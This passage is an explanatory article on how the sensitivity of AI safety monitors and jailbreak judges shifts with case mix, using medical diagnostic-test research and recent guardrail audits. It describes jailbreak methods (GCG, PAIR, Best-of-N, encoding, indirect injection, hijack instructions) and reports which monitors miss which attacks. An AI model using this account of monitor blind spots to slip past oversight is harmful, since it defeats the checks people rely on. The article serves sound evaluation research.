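# Why a safety monitor's sensitivity varies across attack types and output styles

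## What sensitivity measures and why it depends on the cases tested

A safety monitor is an AI system or classifier that flags harmful content or misbehavior. It may check a prompt sent to a language model, the model's reply, or the transcript of an AI agent, which is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. When researchers use a monitor to score a safety test, they call it a judge. For example, a judge might decide whether a prompt built to make a model do what it would normally refuse, known as a jailbreak, succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes, so any error the judge makes directly affects that rate.

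A monitor's sensitivity is the share of harmful items it catches. This share varies with the attack, the kind of harm, the style of the text and the model that produced it, so it is not a fixed property of the monitor. Medical researchers have studied the same dependence in diagnostic tests since the 1970s, and most of the theory comes from their work.

### The basic measures

A case is an item that truly is harmful or misbehaving, and a non-case is one that is not. Telling them apart takes a reference standard, usually labelling by humans, and all the measures below treat its verdict as the truth. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 replies from a language model, of which human labellers have found 100 to be harmful:

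| | Cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that the monitor flags. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cases has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. If the same monitor leaves 855 of 900 non-cases unflagged, its specificity is 95%. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged items that are cases. This monitor flags 80 cases and 45 non-cases, so its precision is 80 of 125, or 64%.

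Precision depends heavily on how common cases are. If the number of non-cases rises to 9,900 while the 100 cases, the sensitivity and the specificity stay the same, the monitor flags 495 harmless replies alongside the 80 harmful ones, and precision drops to 14%. Sensitivity doesn't change in this example because its calculation excludes non-cases, but it can change in other situations.

Many monitors give a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so neither figure means much without the other. Youden's J combines them as sensitivity plus specificity minus one; it is 0.75 for the table above and zero for a test that carries no information. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly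 chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

### How medicine came upon the problem

*Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start in medical practice. It identified two faults that can make a test look better than it is. The first is studying too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. The second is letting those who establish the true diagnosis know the test result, or letting those who read the test know the diagnosis. Human labellers introduce the second fault when they see a monitor's verdict before giving their own.

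The blood marker carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is the standard example of how studying a narrow range of patients can make a test look too accurate (Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, 1994, *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*). An early study found raised CEA in 35 of 36 people with advanced colorectal cancer, a sensitivity of 97%, and much lower levels in healthy people, which suggested that CEA could be used for diagnosis or even screening. Later studies included patients with less advanced cancer, as well as patients with other cancers and other gastrointestinal disorders, who are much harder to distinguish from the target group than healthy people are. Accuracy fell sharply, and doctors stopped using CEA for diagnosis and screening. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers*, a later review of 151 studies, reports a pooled sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 86% for colorectal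 cancer.

Results by stage of disease help explain the fall. *A novel multiplex-protein array for serum diagnostics of colon cancer* combined CEA with a second blood marker, interleukin-8. At a specificity of 86%, the combination detected 21% of stage I cancers, 48% of stage II, 39% of stage III and 93% of stage IV. Each group had only 15 to 28 patients, so the dip at stage III may well be chance, but the gap between stage I and stage IV is too wide to be. If the study had recruited only stage IV patients, it would have reported a sensitivity of 93%.

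Later authors named the phenomenon "spectrum bias", a term Ransohoff and Feinstein had not used. *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?* (Mulherin and Miller, 2002) proposed "spectrum effect" instead and recommended estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for different groups of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) prefers the newer term because variation between subgroups is inherent in how tests perform. "Bias" suggests a mistake that a better study would remove, but perfectly conducted studies of early and late cancers will still find different sensitivities. The spectrum effect is the change in a test's sensitivity or specificity when the case mix changes. The case mix is the proportions in which different kinds of cases and non-cases occur.

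### Why errors gather near the cut-off

Harm comes in degrees, as most diseases do. Replies to a question about explosives can range from a safety warning, through general chemistry, to working instructions. The reference standard sets a threshold on that range, and every reply above it counts as a case. The monitor's score is only a noisy estimate of the true degree of harm, so errors are more likely for replies close to the threshold.

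In an invented example, a monitor's score equals the true degree of harm plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point, and the monitor's threshold is level with the line. The monitor then misses about 2% of cases that lie two points above the line and about 31% of cases that lie half a point above it. It also raises a false alarm on about 31% of non-cases that lie half a point below the line. Sensitivity on a test set is the average chance of detection over all the cases in it, so the same monitor has a sensitivity of about 98% if every case lies two points above the line and about 69% if every case lies half a point above it.

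Usher-Smith and colleagues explored the same idea by simulation. They gave each person a true value X, such as fasting glucose, and counted the disease as present when X was 7 or more. The test measured only Z, an estimate of X with some error. In one simulation, X followed a single bell curve, and they changed the prevalence (the share of people with the disease) by shifting the curve up or down. When the curve was low, few people reached 7 and most of those who did had barely reached it, so sensitivity fell as prevalence fell. Specificity rose because most healthy people were then far below 7. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by 30% over the simulated range.

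Another curve had two humps, one for the healthy and one for the ill, with few people in between. At a prevalence of 20%, the single bell curve gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, while the two-humped curve gave 98% and 99%. Prevalence was the same in both, so the difference arose because the two-humped population has fewer people near the line. A study can produce such a population by accident if it takes its patients from a hospital and its healthy controls from the general public.

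The consequences for someone who acts on a test result can be large. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with cold-like symptoms, about 10% of whom have such an infection. One published study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% each. Out of 1,000 of the doctor's patients, the test would then flag 97 of the 100 infected and 27 of the 900 others, so a positive result would mean a 78% probability of infection. Another study tested a cross-section of the general population and reported a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. On those figures, the test would flag 72 infected patients and 72 uninfected ones, so a positive result would mean a 50% probability of infection. Both calculations already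 use the 10% prevalence among the doctor's patients, so adjusting for prevalence, as textbooks advise, would not correct the error if the doctor relied on the wrong study.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on real samples in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (2021). They ran several coronavirus antibody tests on 856 blood samples from a population survey in a German county, using a laboratory measure of virus neutralisation as the reference standard. Then they removed the 241 samples whose neutralisation values were neither clearly negative nor clearly positive, and repeated the calculations. They had fixed the exclusion rule in advance and did the analysis only once, so they could not search for a striking result.

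| Test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, borderline samples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Roche spike test | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Roche nucleoprotein test | 93.9% | 100% |
| In-house IgG test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| YHLO test | 85.3% | 95.9% |

Removing the borderline samples raises the measured sensitivity of every test, and the weaker tests gain the most. The gap between the best and worst tests is 12 percentage points across the full set, but only about 4 without the borderline samples. The order at the top also changes, though by a margin well within statistical error. Specificity hardly changes, since it was already about 99% or higher for all four tests. A benchmark of blatant attacks should similarly shrink the differences between monitors.

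A test's accuracy depends on more than distance from the line, because a test can also respond to things other than the condition it is meant to detect. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure that kidney failure and pulmonary hypertension can also raise. They also cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease, which had a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in people with higher pressure. This ratio is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, or how many times as often the test is positive in the ill as in the healthy.

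This second route may matter more than the first for monitors, because a text's attack type and style can have little to do with how harmful it is. Detailed instructions for a weapon are far above any reasonable line, but if they are in cipher or a rare language, the monitor may score them low every time. The error would then always be in the same direction, so being far above the line would offer much less protection. The spectrum effect covers both routes, since it requires only that some kinds of case are harder for the test to detect than others.

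### How often accuracy shifts in practice

Researchers can look for the effect by checking whether a test's sensitivity and specificity change with prevalence across many studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, each of which pools studies of one diagnostic test. About one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

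Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated the exercise with far more data, using 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. They sorted the studies within each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence. Compared with the lowest group, the odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest group, and the odds that it correctly cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. By those ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the low-prevalence studies would have about 85% and 81% in the high-prevalence ones. The smaller review had found no consistent pattern for sensitivity, and Murad and colleagues think it may have lacked the statistical power to detect one.

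These are averages, and the shift for a single test can be much larger; Murad and colleagues note earlier reports of changes of up to 40 percentage points. Prevalence is also only a rough proxy for case mix. Specialist clinics see more disease and more severe disease, so prevalence and severity tend to rise together, but not always. An imperfect reference standard or differences in threshold between studies can also link accuracy to prevalence. The one-in-three figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of tests that have a spectrum effect, since a test can depend strongly on case mix in ways that prevalence does not pick up. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied Murad and colleagues' data explicitly discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy.

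### Overall sensitivity as a weighted average

The whole matter comes down to one line of arithmetic. Divide the cases into strata, that is, groups that share a feature such as an attack type, a harm category or a writing style, so that each case belongs to exactly one stratum. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the share of all cases that fall in each stratum, and s₁, s₂ and so on for the monitor's sensitivity within it. Then

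overall sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where the shares add up to one. This is an identity and needs no assumption about the monitor. The left side counts the flagged cases all at once and the right side counts them group by group.

Take a monitor that catches 95% of cases in stratum A, 80% in stratum B and 60% in stratum C, and give it two test sets of 1,000 cases each:

| Stratum | Sensitivity | Cases in set 1 | Caught | Cases in set 2 | Caught |
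|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 700 | 665 | 200 | 190 |
| B | 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 300 | 240 |
| C | 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 500 | 300 |
| All | | 1,000 | 885 | 1,000 | 730 |

Sensitivity is 88.5% on the first set and 73% on the second, even though the monitor, its threshold and its performance within each stratum are the same. Depending on the mix of strata, overall sensitivity could be anything from 60% to 95%. The mix affects overall sensitivity unless sensitivity is equal in all three strata.

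The cancer figures work the same way. Pooling the four stages in the researchers' data gives a sensitivity of 47% for CEA with interleukin-8, which describes none of the stages very well except perhaps stage II. *Spectrum bias*, an article written from a general practice viewpoint, describes the practical difficulty that studies tend to report weighted averages over broad populations, while the doctor needs to know how the test performs in the patient's subgroup.

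Differences in case mix also distort comparisons between monitors. Suppose another monitor is five points worse in every stratum, with sensitivities of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.55. It scores 83.5% on the first test set. If its developers publish that number and the better monitor's developers publish their 73% from the second set, the worse monitor appears to lead by more than ten points. Overall sensitivities from different test sets are comparable only if the case mixes are similar or the strata are about equally hard.

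The same identity holds for specificity, with strata of non-cases in place of strata of cases. Suppose a monitor clears 99% of everyday requests but only 80% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. If the lookalikes make up 5% of non-cases, specificity is about 98%. If they make up half, it is 89.5%, and the false alarm rate is more than five times as high. Precision depends on the mix of cases, the mix of non-cases and the ratio between the two. The AUROC uses no threshold, but it still depends on both mixes because it compares randomly chosen cases with randomly chosen non-cases. The overall AUROC is an average over all pairings of a case stratum with a non-case stratum, weighted by how often each pairing occurs.

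The identity is exact for the items tested. Using it to predict sensitivity elsewhere also assumes that sensitivity within each stratum stays the same, which is less likely when the strata are broad. For example, a "role-play attacks" stratum may contain crude examples in the test set and subtle ones in use. The remedy for this spectrum effect within a stratum is to use finer strata, as far as the number of labelled cases allows.

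### Real variation and badly drawn samples

Two evaluations of a monitor may disagree because their case mixes differ. The mixes may differ because the populations differ or because someone assembled one of the samples badly. Either way, the case mix affects measured sensitivity through the same arithmetic, but the two explanations support different conclusions.

In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) report real variation in sensitivity between patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. They examined tissue under a microscope for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and used a DNA test as the reference standard. The sampling protocol was the same in both countries, and the same pathologists read the slides. Microscopy found 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese group, a sensitivity of 96.2%, and 63 of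 95 in the Mozambican group, or 66.3%. Prevalence explains little of this difference, because the infection was almost universal in both groups, at 98.1% and 93.1% by the DNA test. The likely cause is the density of the bacteria. Among infections that both methods detected, 5.0% of the Portuguese ones were mild, compared with 20.6% of the Mozambican ones. The laboratories prepared the DNA differently in the two countries, but Lunet and colleagues argue that any infections the DNA test missed in Mozambique would make the true gap larger.

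Both sensitivities are valid for the patients they came from, but applying the Portuguese figure in Maputo would be a mistake. A badly drawn sample, however, gives a figure that describes no population in which anyone will use the test. The Catalog of Bias entry *Spectrum bias* describes studies that compare severe cases with healthy controls. Severe cases are easy to detect and healthy controls seldom cause false alarms, so sensitivity and specificity both come out too high. In one review of meta-analyses, studies of this kind overestimated accuracy the most. Their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in the ill divided by the odds in the healthy, was 4.9 times as high as it should have been. The confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the size of the inflation is very uncertain. Other designs that recruited cases and controls separately gave results similar to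 those of studies that followed a single group of patients, which suggests that the problem comes more from leaving out the harder cases between the two extremes than from separate recruitment.

A safety benchmark built from notorious jailbreaks and ordinary small talk has the same defect. If every relevant stratum is present but in the wrong proportions, and the labelled items within each are a fair sample (which selective labelling can prevent), evaluators can reweight the stratum sensitivities to match the mix they expect, though this adds some statistical uncertainty. Reweighting can't make up for a stratum that is missing altogether. For example, the 615 clear-cut blood samples that Einhauser and colleagues kept provide no information about how the tests perform on the 241 they removed.

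## Dividing cases by attack type and harm category

Dividing cases into strata is most informative when a monitor's sensitivity differs widely between strata and little within them. It also helps if the evaluator can estimate how common each stratum will be in use. For harmful text, the obvious ways to divide cases are by attack (the method someone used to get the text) and by harm (what the text could help a person do).

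### Choosing the strata

Most attacks combine several techniques, so they are hard to sort. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sorts 67 jailbreak techniques by the part each one plays in an attack. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request itself, for example inside a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 support the request, for example with a persona or a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the request's form, for example by encoding it, and the other 6 are follow-up messages. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, too many to give each its own stratum. Since every case must belong to exactly one stratum, the practical choice is to sort by one part at a time, such as the core strategy, or to use a small grid, such as core strategy with and without a change of form.

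The choice of strata should also depend on the monitor's input. A monitor that screens prompts receives the disguised request itself, but for a judge given only the original request and the reply, the attack can change only the reply. Two attacks with very different prompts can therefore share a stratum for that judge if their replies look alike.

Harm categories can come from written rules. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. One advantage of ready-made categories is that nobody chose them after seeing the results. With hundreds of possible divisions, some will show large gaps in sensitivity by chance.

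Dividing cases into many strata leaves fewer in each, which makes the sensitivity estimates less precise. If a monitor catches 8 of 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 49% to 94%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval runs from 71% to 87%. A reasonable approach is to start with a few broad strata and split one only when there is reason to expect a difference and there are enough cases to measure it.

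### Gaps between kinds of harm

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails, which are monitors that screen the traffic of a deployed model, on a dataset of more than 100,000 items. Language models wrote the harmful items, each to break a particular rule, and then edited them lightly into harmless twins on the same subject. The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

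F1 is 1 for a monitor that makes no errors and falls towards zero if either precision or sensitivity does. A monitor with a precision of 64% and a sensitivity of 80% has an F1 of 0.71. On items built from Instagram's policies, the mean F1 over all the guardrails was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. F1 normally depends on how common harmful items are, because precision does, but the paired design makes harmful and harmless items about equally common, so this is unlikely to explain the gap between the two categories.

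The sensitivity of a single guardrail also varies widely between domains:

| Guardrail | Online communities | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88% | 77% | 64% | 50% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 87% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| LLM Guard | 83% | 76% | 56% | 33% | 90% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60% | 61% | 66% | 29% | 76% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 49% | 83% | 87% | 36% | 86% |

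LLM Guard catches 33% of cases in code generation (insecure or biased programs) and 90% in cybersecurity (malware, phishing and the like), two categories that an evaluator might well put into one stratum.

LlamaGuard 2 seems to be the best of the five in law, with a sensitivity of 87%, but its F1 there is only 0.622. Together, these figures imply a precision of about 49%, which is no better than flagging at random when half the items are harmful. LlamaGuard 2 therefore reaches 87% in law by flagging nearly everything. In cybersecurity, its sensitivity is almost the same, but its precision is 90%.

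Scoring each group of cases separately can also reveal changes between versions that an average hides. From LlamaGuard 1 to LlamaGuard 4, the mean F1 across the Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of topic, because the domains may also differ in how the harmful requests are disguised. In finance, for example, a language model rewrote each harmful request so that it appeared to serve a good purpose. The labels also depend on how the items were made. If an item written to be harmful does not break its rule, or its twin written to be harmless still does, a guardrail that classifies the item correctly is scored as wrong.

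Timm and colleagues found a smaller but still important gap with human labels. They tested leading language models against jailbreaks and checked their judge on 600 of the replies. The judge counts a jailbreak as successful only if the reply complies, addresses the attacker's goal and contains enough of the harmful content. Requiring all three kept false positives down to 2.3%, but the judge missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks overall, 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyberattacks. Two thirds of the labelled replies came from a sample balanced between those the judge counted as successful jailbreaks and those it didn't, so these rates may need reweighting to represent all replies.

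The difference matters because Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak "universal" in a domain if the judge counts it as successful on at least 75% of the requests there. At the judge's average sensitivity in each domain, a biology jailbreak that truly worked on every request would score about 67% and not qualify, while a cyberattack jailbreak that truly worked on about 85% of requests would. The judge must do better than its average on some biology attacks, since Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in that domain, but a biology jailbreak probably still has to work on a larger share of requests to qualify. The judge's miss rates were similar for the two models with many successful jailbreaks, at 23.0% and 24.7%, which supports comparisons between those models but not between domains.

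Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had several judges score the same replies and found that the judges agreed more on sexual content and harassment than on malware and economic harm. The comparison used no human labels, so it does not show which judge was right. One plausible reason for the difference is that legitimate explanations of malware or finance closely resemble harmful help, so more replies are borderline.

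The effect of an attack can also depend on the type of harm. Kang and colleagues took harmful items that five of the best guardrails had all flagged, and added text optimised to mislead a guardrail. Granite Guardian (5B) then missed 93% of them on average, while WildGuard missed 20%. Under one set of policies, the EU AI Act, the attacks succeeded less often on practices the Act prohibits outright than on risks it regulates less strictly. Measuring sensitivity separately for each attack and for each harm would not capture this interaction.

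### An audit of judges by attack and model

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit that varied the attack, the attacked model and the request, with human labels as the reference standard. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They put them to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B, where the number before the B gives the size in billions of parameters. They used five attacks:

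- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and may sample many replies.
- GCG appends a string of characters, which it optimises to make the model begin with agreement.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but also uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request in the light of earlier replies.
- Best-of-N tries randomly altered copies of the request, up to 10,000 of them, and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful.

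A judge called StrongREJECT scored the replies from 0 to 1, and human labellers saw only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers produced 2,370 labels themselves and obtained another 4,272 through the company Labelbox, for a total of 6,642. Labellers rated each reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated whether the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked.

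Human reviewers judged 1,437 (22%) of the flagged replies they checked to be harmful and 5,205 (78%) to be harmless, so StrongREJECT was wrong about most of them. The paper swaps the two percentages, but the counts add up to the stated total. Most of StrongREJECT's errors do not look like near misses, since the most common human rating was 1.

The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on 2,746 of the labelled replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each pairing of attack and model. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a coin flip scores 50% and Youden's J is 2 × accuracy − 1. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B (J = −0.10) and 58% of the time for Gemma-27B (J = 0.16). Direct requests were among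 the hardest attacks to judge on Llama-3.1-8B and considerably easier on Gemma-27B, so an evaluator can't assume that an attack's effect measured on one model holds for another.

Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because JailJudge's AUROC on replies from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. Having the judges vote would not have helped much either, because they tend to fail on the same replies. Three of them were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on replies that all the other judges got wrong.

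The paper's main finding is that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial safety tests. This is true of the replies it tested, but those replies are an unusual selection. Most attack attempts produce a refusal or an irrelevant reply. StrongREJECT usually clears these, and the labellers never saw the replies it cleared. The harmless replies they did see all contained something that set off StrongREJECT, and the same things may well set off other judges. Specificity depends on the mix of harmless replies, so a judge that clears only 40% of these lookalikes could still have a specificity of 98% over all harmless replies if lookalikes are rare. The harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed are also absent, which could make the remaining harmful replies either easier or harder for other judges to catch.

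In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled replies from HarmBench's own validation set. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of harmful replies with a precision of 83.5%. Three general chat models used as judges had a precision of 81% to 94% but caught only 6% to 65% of harmful replies. Judges can therefore be excellent or very poor on a set like this one, so "near chance" doesn't describe them all.

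The audit still matters for research on attacks because a reported success is a reply that some judge has flagged, and the other judges could barely distinguish real successes from false ones among flagged replies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also proposes ReliableBench, a benchmark made of the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Their average accuracy is 70% on these requests and 57% on all 100, though a figure caption gives the latter as 53%. The smaller set may make comparisons between attacks less noisy, but it is flawed as a test of a judge because it leaves out the requests that judges found harder. Part of the gain in accuracy also probably comes from choosing the requests after seeing the scores.

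### Why repeated sampling collects false positives

Evaluations commonly count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. If the judge has a false positive rate of f and its errors are independent, the chance that n harmless replies are counted as a successful attack is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a false positive rate of 1% and 100 harmless replies, that chance is 63%.

| Harmless replies to one request | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
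|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The judge's false positive rate would have to be no more than about five in a million to keep the chance of at least one false positive below 5% over the 10,000 attempts that Best-of-N allows. Real errors tend to cluster on certain requests rather than occur independently. This lowers the chance for the average request, but the chance still grows with the number of replies.

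Missed cases matter less when there are many samples per request. If 5 of 100 replies to a request are harmful, a judge that catches 60% of harmful replies has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of them. A judge with mediocre sensitivity and excellent specificity on single replies can therefore have excellent sensitivity and terrible specificity on whole requests.

The number of replies sampled per request would affect an attack's success rate even if the judge were perfect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison that gave Generation Exploitation a success rate of 89% and GCG 31%. Generation Exploitation needed only one success among 392 replies to each request, while GCG had a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%.

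Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B at a setting that makes replies highly random. With 50 replies to each request, the success rate was 83%. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though with a different judge. Some of the 83% could be false positives accumulated over the 50 replies. Two attacks are comparable only if they had the same number of tries, so an evaluator should record that number along with the type of attack.

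*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false positives by multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In the paper's leading example, this turns Best-of-N from the most successful attack into the least successful. The correction removes the expected share of false successes but ignores the harmful replies the judge missed. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 200 harmful replies, and the judge flags 150 of them along with 50 harmless ones. The uncorrected success rate is 20%, which is correct only because the 50 false positives offset the 50 missed replies. Precision is 75%, so the corrected rate is 15%, which is too low. For single replies, the corrected rate always equals the true rate times the judge's sensitivity.

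A full correction needs both of the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

The denominator is Youden's J. If J is close to zero, small errors in the estimates become huge errors in the result, and no correction can make the measurement reliable. We cannot estimate StrongREJECT's sensitivity from the audit because no human labelled the replies that StrongREJECT cleared. Labelling a random sample of those replies would make this possible. The error rates must also be measured on the attack being studied. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks using strings of nonsense characters may cause more irrelevant replies that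 common judges wrongly count as successes. They recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each attack method and each target system.

The precision correction has a further mismatch, because precision is measured per reply and the success rate per request. If each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful and the errors are independent, ten flagged replies have about a 92% chance of including at least one harmful one. The paper therefore advises collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

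### Attacks the monitor has not seen

A monitor may do well on an attack type in one dataset and badly on the same type in another, possibly because classifiers learn features specific to their training datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read each prompt. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Any feature that identifies one of these datasets, such as the layout of a business email, also predicts the label, so a classifier can score well without learning to recognize attacks.

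Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Across four language models, the pooled AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher under ordinary cross-validation than under leave-one-dataset-out testing. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.996 under the first method and 0.912 under the second. Part of the gap could come from pooling scores from classifiers that may use slightly different scales, and not from a reduced ability to rank prompts within a dataset.

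Results for single datasets varied much more. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier caught 91% of the prompts in AdvBench when that set was left out, but only 43% of those in HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. The sensitivity for a stratum called "harmful requests" would have been very different depending on which of the two the evaluator used.

To look for the cause, Fomin translated the models' activity into more interpretable features and measured how much each feature's weight in the classifier changed when a dataset was left out. A feature counted as a shortcut if leaving out some dataset cut its weight by at least half or reversed its sign. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, and stricter or looser versions gave shares from 14% to 56%.

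Another classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so the features contained plenty of dataset information that could serve as a shortcut. But when Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features found for Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Learned dataset cues remain a plausible but unproven explanation.

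The same study compared existing monitors by attack category. Indirect injection here means instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email, and extraction means attempts to get hidden information, such as a password in the model's instructions.

| | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Llama as judge | Fomin's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 37% | 97% | 86% | 65% |
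| Jailbreaks caught | 49% | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| Indirect injections caught | 37% | 27% | 7% | 53% |
| Extraction attempts caught | 100% | 15% | 32% | 69% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

LlamaGuard would outperform the other monitors on a test set of plain harmful requests but do worse than them on a test set of extraction attempts. The last three monitors have similar false positive rates, so differences in how readily they flag are unlikely to explain much of this change in ranking.

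In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors on different attacks, keeping each detector's threshold fixed. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset. The table gives the resulting sensitivities. "Hijack" instructions contain nothing harmful but change what the model does, for example by making it translate its answer.

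| Attack | Cases | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 86% | 99% | 92% |
| Injections typed as prompts | 263 | 45% | 47% | 16% |
| Harmful instructions in documents | 60 | 35% | 78% | 10% |
| Hijack instructions in documents | 150 | 31% | 31% | 3% |

If Biswas had put all instructions in documents into one stratum, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 would have had a sensitivity of 44%, which doesn't describe its sensitivity to either kind of instruction. Further tests suggest that this detector responds mainly to harmful wording, which hijack instructions lack. False positives also rose on documents, with ProtectAI-v2 flagging 40% of harmless documents at the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

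A general chat model used as a fourth detector missed 80.5% of the hijack instructions, but a lower threshold would have caught more. Its AUROC on them was 0.909, so it ranked most of them above harmless documents. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.424 on the same attacks, which is worse than chance, and no threshold would make it useful there. Biswas also emphasises that the three released detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless. That follows largely from their thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, because any attack a detector misses must score below its threshold.

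Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The accuracy of the best, Qwen3Guard-8B, dropped from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Accuracy depends on both sensitivity and specificity, and about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that flags almost nothing would therefore be much less accurate on the new prompts, even if its sensitivity were the same on both sets.

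The published totals allow approximate sensitivities to be calculated. The paper's counts by source do not add up, but using its overall figures of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts gives the accuracies it reports. The sensitivities below are ranges because it is unknown how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guardrail cleared.

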